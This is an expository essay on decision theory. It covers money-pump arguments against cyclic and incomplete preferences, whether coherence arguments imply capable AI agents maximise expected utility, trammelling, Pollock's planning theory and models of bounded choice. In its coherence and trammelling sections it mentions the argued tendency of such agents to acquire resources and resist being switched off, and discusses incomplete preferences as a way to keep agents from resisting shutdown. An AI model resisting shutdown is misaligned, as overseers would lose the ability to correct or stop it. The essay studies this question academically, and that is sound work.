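An agent with cyclic preferences can lose money through a series of trades, each of which it prefers to make. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She starts with the full professorship. The dean charges her $20 to swap it for the assistant post and another $20 to swap that for the associate post. She then pays a third $20 to return to the full professorship, which leaves her with her original job and $60 less.

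If she knew the offers in advance, she could avoid this loss by backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and using those predictions to choose now. But the dean can arrange the offers so that foresight doesn't help. He first offers to settle on the full professorship if she pays $20. If she refuses, he offers her the associate post for free, and if she refuses that too, he offers the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. But she would accept the assistant post over the full professorship, so refusing the associate post would leave her with the assistant post, which she likes less. She would therefore accept the associate post. If she would rather pay $20 for the full professorship than take the associate post for free, she pays now for a job she could have kept by refusing every offer.

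### The pump against incomplete preferences

Suppose the courier has a booking for route A. A dispatcher offers to swap A for B and, if the courier accepts, offers to swap B for A-minus. The courier does not rank A against B or B against A-minus, so it may accept both swaps. If it does, it drives A-minus, which is slower and less safe than A, the route it could have kept.

To conclude from this that incomplete preferences are irrational, we need several premises:

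1. **Permission:** An agent may choose either of two incomparable options.
2. **Foresight:** The agent knows all the offers in advance.
3. **Backward induction:** It predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
4. **Separability:** What it may choose at any point depends only on what it can still reach, and not on what it passed up.
5. **Unexploitability:** A rational agent that knows the offers does not end up with a worse version of something it could have kept.

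The courier's preferences allow the loss but don't force it, since the courier may also keep A or stop at B. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone, because the dispatcher may only get the courier to trade A for B. He also argues that a rational agent would refuse the first swap. If the courier accepts both swaps, at least one must be irrational. By separability, taking A-minus over B is not irrational, because A is no longer available by then. Giving up A must therefore be irrational, and whether that choice is rational cannot depend on what the courier does next.

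Gustafsson then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. It also uses the routes B-minus, with speed 2 and safety 8, and A-double-minus, with speed 7 and safety 1. The courier starts with A, and each refusal leads to the next offer.

| Offer | If the courier refuses | What a cautious courier does |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus | The dispatcher offers A-double-minus | Accepts |
| A-double-minus | The dispatcher offers B | Accepts or refuses |
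| B | The dispatcher offers B-minus | Accepts |
| B-minus | It keeps A | Accepts or refuses |

The courier reasons from the bottom up. It cannot rank B-minus against A, so it might end up with either. Refusing B therefore risks getting B-minus, which is worse than B, with no chance of anything better, so the courier would accept B. It also cannot rank A-double-minus against B, so it might take either. Refusing A-minus therefore risks getting A-double-minus, which is worse than A-minus, with no chance of anything better. The courier therefore accepts A-minus, although it would have kept A by refusing all four offers.

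### Which premise carries the argument

Gustafsson's argument for completeness depends mostly on separability. If the courier plans to refuse every offer, and follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, it keeps A without choosing against its preferences, because it does not prefer any of the four offers to A. Gustafsson agrees that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to stick to their plans in this way. The same policy would not save the professor, because she would have to turn down the assistant post while preferring it to the job she had. The argument against cyclic preferences is therefore stronger than the argument against incomplete ones.

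Gustafsson denies that rationality requires sticking to a plan in this way. Suppose the courier has refused B and now has to choose between A and B-minus. Its only reason for not planning to end up with B-minus was that it could have had B instead, and B is no longer available. Taking B-minus would make the earlier refusal look foolish, but that refusal is in the past. This is a reasonable argument that deviating is not irrational at that moment. The argument matters less to a designer, who can program the courier to follow its plan whether or not rationality requires it.

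A robot might also know that its tie-breaking code will select B over A-minus. Gustafsson holds that it should still refuse to swap A for B, because his argument does not rely on any assumption about what the agent expects to do. This conclusion is hard to accept when the robot's code makes it impossible to end up with A-minus.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on this step, because they assume completeness. To the objection that completeness is too demanding for a limited mind, he replies that an agent needs only a procedure for ranking any pair it considers, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

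### Does Suzumura consistency protect an agent?

Bradley remarks that Suzumura-consistent preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps, since they contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict preference. This is true of an agent that trades only for options at least as good as what it has. If such trades led it from A to something worse than A, they would complete a cycle that Suzumura consistency excludes. The courier's preferences are transitive, and therefore Suzumura consistent, but the courier can still end up with A-minus because it also accepts swaps between options it cannot rank.

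In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or forgo a sure gain. Petersen proves that a Suzumura-consistent agent that chooses by strong maximality is unexploitable when outcomes are certain, even if it never looks ahead. Bradley's remark therefore holds for compelled losses but not for permitted ones.

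Looking ahead can leave an agent worse off. In Gustafsson's four-offer pump, a short-sighted courier would refuse A-minus because it already holds A, but a courier that takes its own later choices into account has to accept.

### Will capable agents have complete preferences?

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas many writers on AI safety have claimed that sufficiently capable artificial agents will in fact maximise expected utility. Either claim could be true without the other. A very capable agent might not be fully rational in the philosophical sense, and training might give an agent complete preferences even if rationality does not require them.

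Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an artificial intelligence has a practical reason to keep its preferences consistent, because inconsistent preferences would lead it to defeat its own purposes. Someone who pays a penny to trade through a cycle of pizza toppings, ending with the one they started with, has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have served them strictly better. If capable agents avoid dominated strategies, and only expected utility maximisers can reliably do so, then capable agents will be expected utility maximisers. Writers often go on to argue that such agents would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

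The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the middle step. He went through the results that people usually cite:

| Result | What it establishes | Where completeness comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | It is one of the axioms |
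| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break certain rules will accept bets that lose for certain | Nowhere, since they concern beliefs |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Nowhere, for the same reason |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability | The theorem assumes it from the start |

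Of these, only the Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem refer to dominated strategies. Thornley traces the broader claim to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook preferences without cycles for a complete ranking. Money-pump arguments do connect completeness to dominated strategies, but they need premises, such as separability, that one can deny.

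A critic of Thornley's article found completeness a reasonable assumption and Thornley's argument weak, and asked for a concrete case in which a highly intelligent and economically useful system has incomplete preferences and does not look foolish. The request is fair, but it raises a different argument. Thornley accepts that future systems may maximise expected utility for other reasons, and that systems that don't could still be dangerous.

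AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* takes the more modest view that coherence arguments describe a pressure on AI systems. It also discusses an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that gives the highest value to twitching, so knowing that an agent's behaviour fits a utility function tells us little about what it will do. The pressure pushes an agent towards complete preferences only if gaps in its preferences leave it worse off, which depends on how it chooses between options that its preferences don't rank.

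### Decision rules for the same offers

The dispatcher's two swaps test whether a rule avoids a sure loss. Reversing them, so that the courier starts with A-minus and can swap it for B and then B for A, tests whether the rule secures a sure gain. These are the routes that the courier might end up with under different rules:

| Rule | Starts with A, can get B, then A-minus | Starts with A-minus, can get B, then A |
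|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that is not for something worse | A, B or A-minus | A-minus, B or A |
| Swap only for something strictly better | A | A-minus |
| Refuse anything worse than an option passed up earlier | A or B | A-minus, B or A |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A or B |

In an earlier essay, *Why Subagents?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth modeled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. He proposed that such an agent swap only for something strictly better. This rule prevents losses, but it leaves the courier with A-minus when two swaps would have brought it A.

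Thornley's rule is to refuse anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. He shows that this rule never makes a foresighted agent choose against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent gave up x and now has to choose between y and z. If y is worse than x, the rule requires the agent to choose z. This would go against its preferences only if z were worse than y. But then, by transitivity, z would also be worse than x. Since both remaining options would be worse than x, a foresighted agent would have kept x.

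The rule also defeats Gustafsson's longer pump. A courier that has passed up B will not take B-minus, and one that has passed up A-minus will not take A-double-minus. Refusing A-minus can then lead only to A or B, neither of which is worse than A-minus, so caution no longer gives the courier a reason to accept it. In the reversed case, the rule alone does not stop the courier from keeping A-minus, because the courier has not yet passed anything up. Thornley later added a forward-looking part that makes an agent give up A-minus if it foresees the offer of A.

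Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, combines both parts. At each point, the agent may follow a plan if:

1. the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
2. it was not strictly worse than an acceptable plan that was available earlier.

A courier that starts with A can plan to keep A, to take B and keep it, or to take B and then trade it for A-minus. The courier prefers A to A-minus, so only the plans that end with A or B are acceptable. If the courier takes B, both B and A-minus are strongly maximal among the remaining options, but A-minus is worse than the A it gave up, so the courier keeps B. The second condition only selects among plans that satisfy the first, so it never makes the courier choose something it disprefers.

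### What Petersen's theorems establish

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen considers several methods:

| Planning method | When the rule avoids sure losses and missed sure gains |
|---|---|
| Naive: choose the best plan now, and reconsider at every step | Under certainty, and under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
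| Sophisticated: use backward induction, following each tied option separately | Under certainty and uncertainty, even when probabilities depend on the agent's plans |
| Resolute: choose a plan once and carry it out | Always, because the agent never abandons a plan that was best at the start |

Probabilities can depend on plans when someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. Petersen also proves that ordinary strong maximality is not enough for a sophisticated planner. Backward induction compares options a few at a time, and because strong maximality violates expansion, an option that is acceptable in each of these comparisons may be unacceptable on the full menu.

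These results hold for agents with exact probabilities, stable preferences and finitely many plans. They show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every dominated strategy, but not that training will produce such agents. One objection is that anyone who can build an agent with this rule could just as easily build an equally capable one with complete preferences, which would not need the rule. That would matter to a designer who cares only about capability, but some designers want incomplete preferences for other reasons, such as keeping an agent from resisting shutdown.

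### The case for completing preferences by contract

Wentworth changed his mind about the committee in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where he and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to a more complete ranking. Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new topping. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3, while John values them at 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second.

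They could agree in advance to give up some of these vetoes. Suppose they expect 100 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 200 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, on separate occasions. They could agree that John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one half.

| Expected number of pizzas | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| With the contract | 0 | 200 | 100 |

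The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, a change both of them like. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a suitable lottery over commitments exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either, as with A, A-minus and B. The agent can keep using such lotteries to improve its position until no such pattern remains, and a utility function then represents its preferences.

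Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous one, and they list several weaknesses. The friends ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The friends must also agree on which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract that suits them both.

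Thornley answers that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gap in the agent's preferences. A foresighted agent that follows Thornley's rule will give up mushroom when it knows that pepperoni will follow, so it does not need a contract. A short-sighted agent loses out but does not know it, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Even an outside designer cannot always help a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences. Suppose the courier must choose between routes A and B, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, taking B would lead to an offer of an improved A. In the second, taking A would lead to an offer of an improved B. If the courier takes A with probability p, its chance of missing an improved version of the route it took is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If the first situation instead has probability 0.6, always taking B lowers this chance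 to 0.4, but the courier then never takes the original A, and the designer may have no reason to want that.

Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which offers are coming, and that small decision trees give most possible trades a probability of zero. Thornley replies that an uncertain agent can treat its options as lotteries. If there is a 50 per cent chance that an offer of A will follow B, and the courier would accept it with probability q, then swapping A-minus for B gives a q/2 chance of A and otherwise B. If the courier cannot rank this lottery against A-minus, neither choice is dominated. Petersen's theorems also cover uncertainty and finite trees of any size, but they require the agent to have considered each possible offer and given it a probability.

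### Trammelling

A rule that takes past options into account may make an agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. Researchers call this trammelling. For example, suppose the courier can choose A or B on Monday and A-minus or B on Friday, and its client cares about total speed and total safety over the week.

| Monday, then Friday | Total speed | Total safety |
|---|---|---|
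| A, then A-minus | 17 | 5 |
| A, then B | 12 | 12 |
| B, then A-minus | 11 | 11 |
| B, then B | 6 | 18 |

Taking B and then A-minus is worse in both respects than taking A and then B, and no other plan is worse than any alternative. So once the courier has taken B on Monday, it must take B again on Friday, as if it preferred B to A-minus.

Petersen argues that this is not trammelling if the courier knew both menus on Monday. It had three acceptable plans and simply picked one and carried it out. If it faced the same week again, it might take A on Monday, so its choice of B on Friday does not reveal a preference for B over A-minus. The same holds if the courier was uncertain about Friday's menu but assigned probabilities to the possible menus, because its plans could cover each one.

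An earlier choice can restrict what an agent may do later if the agent had not considered the later offer. Suppose the courier takes B over A and then unexpectedly gets an offer to swap B for A-minus. Petersen extends his rule to such cases by forbidding the agent to accept something when it knew it could have had something better. The courier must then refuse A-minus, although its preferences alone permit the swap and it could have accepted if it had never had the chance to take A.

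Petersen proves that trammelling has limits. It does not occur if an unexpected turn offers only options that the agent had already considered. If new options appear, we can sort all the options into classes so that any two in the same class are comparable and any two in different classes are not. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. The courier's four routes form three classes, with A and A-minus in one, B in another and C in the third, so the choice among A, B and C stays arbitrary however many offers follow.

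The proof assumes that no chance events occur and that preferences and comparability are both transitive. On a longer list of routes, comparability under the courier's rule is not transitive. For example, a route with speed 1 and safety 1 is worse than both A and B, and so comparable with each, but A and B are not comparable with each other. The guarantee therefore does not cover most menus of routes scored for speed and safety.

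In comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth disputes whether Petersen has proved the right thing. He argues that for purposes such as shutdown, the agent's actions matter, not which plans were acceptable before it started. He thinks the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the first step. Petersen replies that acceptability at the outset shows which outcomes the agent does not mind exchanging for one another, and that this determines whether it has a reason to interfere with which one occurs.

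Both descriptions of the agent's behaviour are accurate, but they matter in different situations. A robot that starts afresh on each trip shows the gaps in its preferences by varying its choices between trips. If it runs for years and treats everything it does as one long plan, people who deal with it later may see little of that variety. Clearing its memory would restore its freedom to choose, but a dispatcher who cleared it between the two swaps could again get the courier from A to A-minus.

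Thornley also raises a problem for his own side. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist a change that reverses this preference, because it would then choose y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for x, since choosing x was already acceptable to it. So even if nothing leads an agent to fill its gaps itself, it may not resist someone else filling them.

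## Open-ended option sets and bounded rationality

Petersen's theorems cover agents that have finitely many plans and have considered each offer they might receive. A robot that invents plans as it works may meet neither condition. A better ranking won't help the robot if its menu has no best option, or if it never finds the best one.

### Menus without an end

Some menus contain an endless series of better options. Suppose the courier can charge its battery for any positive whole number of minutes before setting off, and n minutes of charging has a utility of 1 − 1/n. Every extra minute is an improvement, so no option is optimal or even maximal, even though the ranking is complete and transitive and has a utility function.

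The utilities never exceed 1, so the robot can settle for coming close. Charging for 100 minutes gets within 0.01 of the limit. Often the designer has also forgotten a drawback of waiting, and including it restores a best option. If each minute lowers utility by 0.01, the total is highest at ten minutes. But if utilities rise without limit and waiting has no drawback, the robot gives up an arbitrarily large gain whenever it stops, and it needs some other reason to stop.

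Plans can also be open-ended, because the robot can usually add another step. It can deliver a parcel, deliver it and recharge, or do both and then collect tomorrow's parcels.

Finally, the robot may not have thought of some of its options. A courier robot whose map omits the ferry has no preference between the ferry and the coast road. A best route may exist, and the robot may already be on it, but it cannot know that the route is the best.

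### Pollock's argument against optimal plans

Planning software usually looks for the plan with the highest expected value. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that this is the wrong aim for an agent such as a planetary rover, which has many goals and keeps learning about its surroundings.

Pollock starts with single actions. In his example, a robot has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Suppose, to add numbers, that each load is worth 10 and that carrying both at once would do 5 worth of damage to the springs. Overloading the truck is then worth 15, more than carrying either load alone, but two separate trips are worth 20. The robot should therefore evaluate plans, which are groups of actions. A defender of the usual theory can correctly reply that the value of taking the gold alone should include the silver trip that will follow. But the robot can only calculate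 this value if it has some idea of what it will do next, so it still has to consider plans.

The robot doesn't have to choose between two plans if it can carry out both. Pollock says that two plans compete when combining them is worth less than one of them alone. The natural rule is then to adopt a plan if no competing plan has a higher expected value.

This rule fails because plans differ in scope. Suppose an office robot has to deliver one copy of a document. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 8, and delivering it to office 2 is worth 7. Recharging the battery is worth another 4.

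| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Office 1 | 8 |
| Office 2 | 7 |
| Office 2, then recharge | 11 |
| Office 1, then recharge | 12 |

Office 1 is the better destination, but just going there is worse than going to office 2 and recharging. That plan is worse than going to office 1 and recharging, which is in turn worse than some plan to go to office 2 and run yet another errand. If the robot can always add a worthwhile errand, every plan is worse than some other plan, so the rule forbids them all.

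One might object that the robot shouldn't combine the two goals, because recharging has nothing to do with the document. Pollock answers that the two trips with the gold and the silver also combine separate goals, and the combined plan was right in that case.

### Improving a master plan

Pollock's alternative is to evaluate changes to everything the robot intends to do. He calls the combination of all its adopted but unfinished plans the master plan, M. If C is a change, which may add some plans and delete others, its marginal expected value is

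MEV(C, M) = EV(M after C) − EV(M).

The robot should make the change exactly when this is positive. Pollock calls the method locally global planning because the robot makes small plans but judges them by their effect on the whole plan.

Suppose the office robot first thinks of delivering to office 2. Adding that delivery to an empty master plan gains 7, so the robot adopts it. When it thinks of office 1, it swaps the destinations and gains 1. Recharging then gains 4. The robot arrives at a plan worth 12 without having to show that nothing better exists, and if it has to leave early, it acts on the best plan it has.

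Recalculating the whole master plan for every errand would be slow. Pollock suggests that the robot assume by default that the values of separate plans add up, then look for exceptions, such as two errands that both need most of the battery. The robot can often repair a conflict by reordering the steps. Pollock offers these suggestions tentatively and did not build a planner that follows them.

A robot following the rule could make improvements worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, never gaining more than 1 in total, while overlooking a change worth 5. Pollock accepts that a full theory must explain which changes the agent considers. It would also have to explain how long the agent should think, given that thinking takes time.

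Pollock also assumes that every master plan has an expected value, so he argues against optimality, not against a single utility function. A designer could adapt his method to incomplete preferences by having the robot switch only to a better master plan. If the robot may also switch between plans it cannot rank, it would need to remember which plans it gave up, as with the dispatcher's swaps.

### Does a complete policy restore the optimum?

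A plan that covers everything the agent will ever do cannot be extended with further errands. Two such plans always compete, and the agent can compare them by expected value. Pollock rejects this reply because no real agent could construct such a plan. An agent that distinguishes situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

This objection is weaker than the one about errands, because it implies only that the agent can't find the best complete plan, not that there isn't one. One of Pollock's own examples shows that an agent can sometimes find an optimum without listing every situation. A table holds 300 blocks, and the agent earns $100 for each one it removes. It has 300 chances to press a button. Each press costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift a particular block. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy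 block only one time in ten. Between presses the agent can pay $1 to see which blocks remain.

A policy covering every state of knowledge the agent could reach would need more than 10⁷⁴⁴ entries. Yet people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. A first press succeeds 55 per cent of the time. A block that remains after one press must be greasy, so a second press would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. Pollock reports that none of the decision-theoretic planners he surveyed could solve this problem, and he concludes that agents should make local plans. But the plan that people find is optimal, and they can prove it with the short argument above.

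Another way to restore the optimum is to compare programs instead of plans. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed this idea in the 1990s and called it bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better on average in the environments the agent may face. Only finitely many different programs can fit in a fixed memory, so one of them must be at least as good as the rest. If the designer's preferences have gaps but no strict cycles, there is still a maximal program.

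Bounded optimality answers the claim that optimality is undefined, but it leaves most of the work to the designer, who has to assign probabilities to environments, including ones with features nobody has thought of, and then search a huge set of programs. The best program might well be one that keeps improving a master plan. Bounded optimality is therefore better seen as a standard for judging designs such as Pollock's than as a rival method of planning.

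Pollock allows that a mail-delivery robot could work well by looking for optimal plans, because its designer can limit the tasks and the facts that matter. A courier that chooses among the streets on a fixed map has an ordinary finite menu. It needs Pollock's approach only if it also has to take on new goals and find new ways to achieve them.

### Finding options in batches

Suppose the courier robot's route finder produces a few routes at a time. The robot can delete the routes it rejects as it goes if its choices satisfy path independence, which means that choosing in stages leaves the same options as choosing all at once.

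If the courier first finds A-minus and B, it keeps both because it cannot rank them. When it then finds A and C, it drops A-minus because A is better, which leaves A, B and C. If it finds A and A-minus first, it drops A-minus before it finds B and C, and ends up with the same three routes. For any number of batches, the shortlist contains exactly the routes the courier would have kept if it had seen all the routes found so far together.

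The courier also never needs to store more than 11 pairs of scores, however long the route finder runs. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 11 possible speeds, and the shortlist needs only one pair for each, because the safer of two equally fast routes beats the other.

But the robot must keep every acceptable route, not just the one it would pick. Suppose it sees A and B, picks B by tossing a coin and deletes A. If A-minus then arrives, the robot cannot rank it against B and may take it, even though it has already seen A, which is better in both respects.

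Strong maximality doesn't allow safe deletion when preferences are intransitive, like those of the teacher who ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol. If she deletes the candidates she rejects, the result depends on who applies first:

| First batch | Survivors | Arrives later | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Ann | Carol | Ann or Carol |
| Ann and Carol | Ann and Carol | Bob | Ann |
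| Bob and Carol | Bob and Carol | Ann | Ann |
| Ann, Bob and Carol | Ann | Nobody | Ann |

Carol can win only if Bob is out of consideration before she arrives. The teacher could prevent this by keeping Bob's file, but any rejected candidate might turn out to be equal to a later one, so the teacher would have to keep every file. A robot with limited memory would do better to use maximality, or to make its preferences transitive before it starts choosing.

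### Models of bounded choice

Economists and psychologists have modelled agents that don't compare all their options on a single scale. The models differ in what they assume and in how much inconsistency they allow:

| Model | What it assumes | What it can violate | What it still rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | The agent takes the first option that meets a fixed standard | Contraction, if the search order changes | Any inconsistency, if the order is fixed |
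| Threshold | The agent misses small differences in utility | Expansion | Cycles of strict preference |
| Shortlisting | The agent uses two criteria in a fixed order | Contraction | An option that wins every pairwise choice but loses on the full menu |
| Limited attention | The agent has a complete ranking but overlooks some options | Contraction and union | No pattern with three options, most patterns with four |
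| Multiple rationales | The agent uses one of several complete rankings on each menu | Contraction and union | Nothing |
| Random utility | The agent's utilities vary from one choice to the next | Contraction, between one choice and the next | An added option that makes an existing one more likely |

In models of shortlisting, limited attention and multiple rationales, the agent selects exactly one option from each menu. Expansion then holds trivially, and the agent satisfies contraction exactly when it always chooses the menu's highest option in some complete ranking.

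### Good enough, or too close to tell

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, proposed in 1955 that people satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough. Suppose the courier accepts any route that scores at least 3 for both speed and safety. A, B and C qualify, and it takes whichever it finds first. If it always searches in the order A, B, C and takes A-minus only when nothing qualifies, its choices match the complete ranking A, B, C, A-minus. If the search order changes, it may take A on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same menu.

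A low standard can also lead the courier to take a dominated route. If 2 is good enough, it will take A-minus whenever it finds A-minus before A. Pollock contrasts his planner with a satisficer, which keeps an acceptable plan once it has found one. His planner replaces its plan as soon as it finds a better one, and will adopt a poor plan for the time being if that is better than doing nothing.

In 1956 Duncan Luce described agents that cannot notice small differences. In his model, x ≻ y holds only when u(x) exceeds u(y) by some fixed amount, which gives a ranking economists call a semiorder. For example, the coffee drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of ten or more grains. She may take either of two cups with 6 and 12 grains, but if an unsweetened cup is also available, she rejects only the one with 12. This violates expansion, but her strict preferences are transitive,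 so maximal choice is path independent and she can safely discard cups she rejects.

If she keeps only one cup at a time, she can still end up with one she likes less than her first, for example by swapping a cup with no grains for one with 6, and then that one for a cup with 12. A semiorder also cannot represent the courier's ranking of A, A-minus, B and B-minus, for the same reason that intervals cannot.

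Bounded agents can also choose badly while being consistent. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, model people who ignore how their actions will change their own state of mind. Suppose drinking adds 1 to a person's payoff whether he is sober or drunk, and being drunk lowers his payoff by 2. Since he takes his state as given, he drinks, and he ends up with −1 when he could have had 0. Choices of this kind satisfy contraction and never form pairwise cycles. A designer who tests a robot only for consistency would miss similar faults, such as choosing a speed without allowing for its effect on the battery.

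### Shortlisting

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti) studies agents that eliminate options by one criterion and then choose among the rest by another. For example, an arbitrator might first discard any allocation that is worse for everyone than some other allocation, and then pick the fairest of those that remain.

Suppose the courier compares routes by traffic first and length second. Its traffic data are rough, so it treats one route as quieter than another only if that route has at least five fewer cars per minute.

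| Route | Cars per minute | Length |
|---|---|---|
| D | 14 | 5 km |
| E | 10 | 6 km |
| F | 18 | 4 km |

Only E and F differ enough in traffic for the first criterion to matter. The courier takes E over F because it is quieter, D over E because it is shorter, and F over D because it is shorter. These choices form a cycle, although each criterion is transitive. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, show that such cycles are a general feature of the model even when all the criteria are transitive.

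When all three routes are available, E eliminates F and the courier takes D. This violates contraction, because the courier rejects D when F is the only alternative. Comparing routes in batches is also risky, because if the courier compares two routes and then compares the winner with the third, it always ends up with the route it found last.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that two criteria applied in a fixed order can explain an agent's choices if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions. The first, union, requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen when the menus are combined. The second, Weak WARP, relaxes the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the agent chooses x over y when they are the only options, and also chooses x from a larger menu that includes y, then it never chooses y from a subset of that menu that contains both. For example, someone who chooses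 steak over fish, and still chooses steak when the menu adds a long list of pizzas, will not switch to fish when it adds only some of those pizzas.

Union makes the model testable. If an agent chooses a route over each of the others in pairs but rejects it when all are available, no pair of criteria can explain these choices, since neither criterion could have eliminated the route. More than two criteria could not explain them either.

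The proof also shows how to construct criteria from choices. In the first round, x eliminates y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, and the pairwise choices decide the second round. For the courier, this gives a first criterion under which D eliminates E and E eliminates F. The construction reproduces every choice, but this is not the courier's real first criterion, because the courier actually picks D over E based on length. An observer can therefore confirm that a robot's choices are consistent with shortlisting and still not know which criterion the robot applies first.

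Manzini and Mariotti cite experiments in which cyclic choices were common. In one, 64 per cent of subjects made at least one cycle among three options. As with Tversky's gambles, some of these cycles may reflect changing preferences or mistakes.

### Limited attention

An agent may also have a complete ranking but overlook some of its options. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) models an agent that chooses the best option it notices. The only restriction on what it notices is that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change which others it notices. A shopper who looks only at the first page of search results satisfies this, and so does a buyer who considers only the three cheapest suppliers.

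This model can explain the courier's choices among D, E and F in two ways. The courier might prefer F to D and D to E, but overlook F whenever E is available. Or it might prefer D to E and E to F, but overlook D when F is the only alternative. The explanations rank F differently, but both rank D above E. An observer can infer this preference directly from the choices. The courier takes D when all three routes are available but switches to F when E is removed, so it must have noticed E and chosen D over it.

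Such inferences can contradict what someone appears to prefer. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The shop moves product x there only when y has sold out, so she never buys x when y is in stock and may appear to prefer y. When all the products are in stock, she buys z. When y sells out she switches to x, and when z sells out too she switches to t. The first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and the second that she prefers x to z, so she actually prefers x to y.

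The drawback is that the model rules out too little. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that it fits every possible pattern of choice from three options, including one in which a client picks a route over each alternative in pairs but not from the full menu. With four options it fits 324 of 864 patterns, counting patterns that differ only in labels as one. They therefore study stricter versions, such as one in which the agent considers only the options that take the least effort to examine. Several of these are equivalent to models that explain choice quite differently, including a form of shortlisting. In each case some preference ranking is compatible with both explanations, so a designer can sometimes identify what a client likes without knowing how she chooses.

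### One ranking for each menu

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, let the agent use different complete rankings on different menus. Suppose a robot takes the fastest route unless that route's safety score is below 4, in which case it takes the safest. From B and C it takes C, which is faster and safe enough. When A is also available, A is the fastest but scores only 3 for safety, so the robot switches to B, the safest. These choices violate contraction, but two rankings, one by speed and one by safety, explain them.

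Any choices can be explained this way, and with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. Let b be an option the agent does not choose from the full menu, and for every other option a, write down a ranking with a first and b second. If the agent chooses a from some menu, a's ranking explains it. If it chooses b, the menu must be missing some option, and that option's ranking puts b first among the rest.

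The important quantity is therefore the number of rankings. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options N grows, almost all choice functions need the full N − 1 rankings, so it would be informative to find that two rankings explain an agent's choices among twenty options. But the count can be misleading about how simple a rule is. The rule "always order the second most expensive wine" fits in one sentence, yet explaining it takes three rankings for eight wines and four for sixteen.

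### Random utility and Boltzmann policies

In a random utility model, the agent's utilities vary from one choice to the next, and it chooses whichever option has the highest utility at the time. The academic whose favourite meeting place depends on the day is an example. Adding an option in such a model can make the existing options less likely to be chosen, but never more likely.

Adding an option can, however, change the odds between the existing ones. In an example from *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), action *a* is worth 2 or 5 and action *b* is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. The agent takes *a* three times as often as *b*. If it can also take *c*, which is always worth 3, it takes *a* only twice as often as *b*.

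Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. This condition is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is about probabilities and differs from contraction. Reinforcement learning programs often satisfy it by using a Boltzmann policy, which takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(βq(a)) / Σ exp(βq(b)),

where q is an action's estimated long-run value and the sum covers every available action b. A higher β makes the best action more likely. Random utility gives the same formula if each action's value has independent noise with a particular distribution, the Gumbel.

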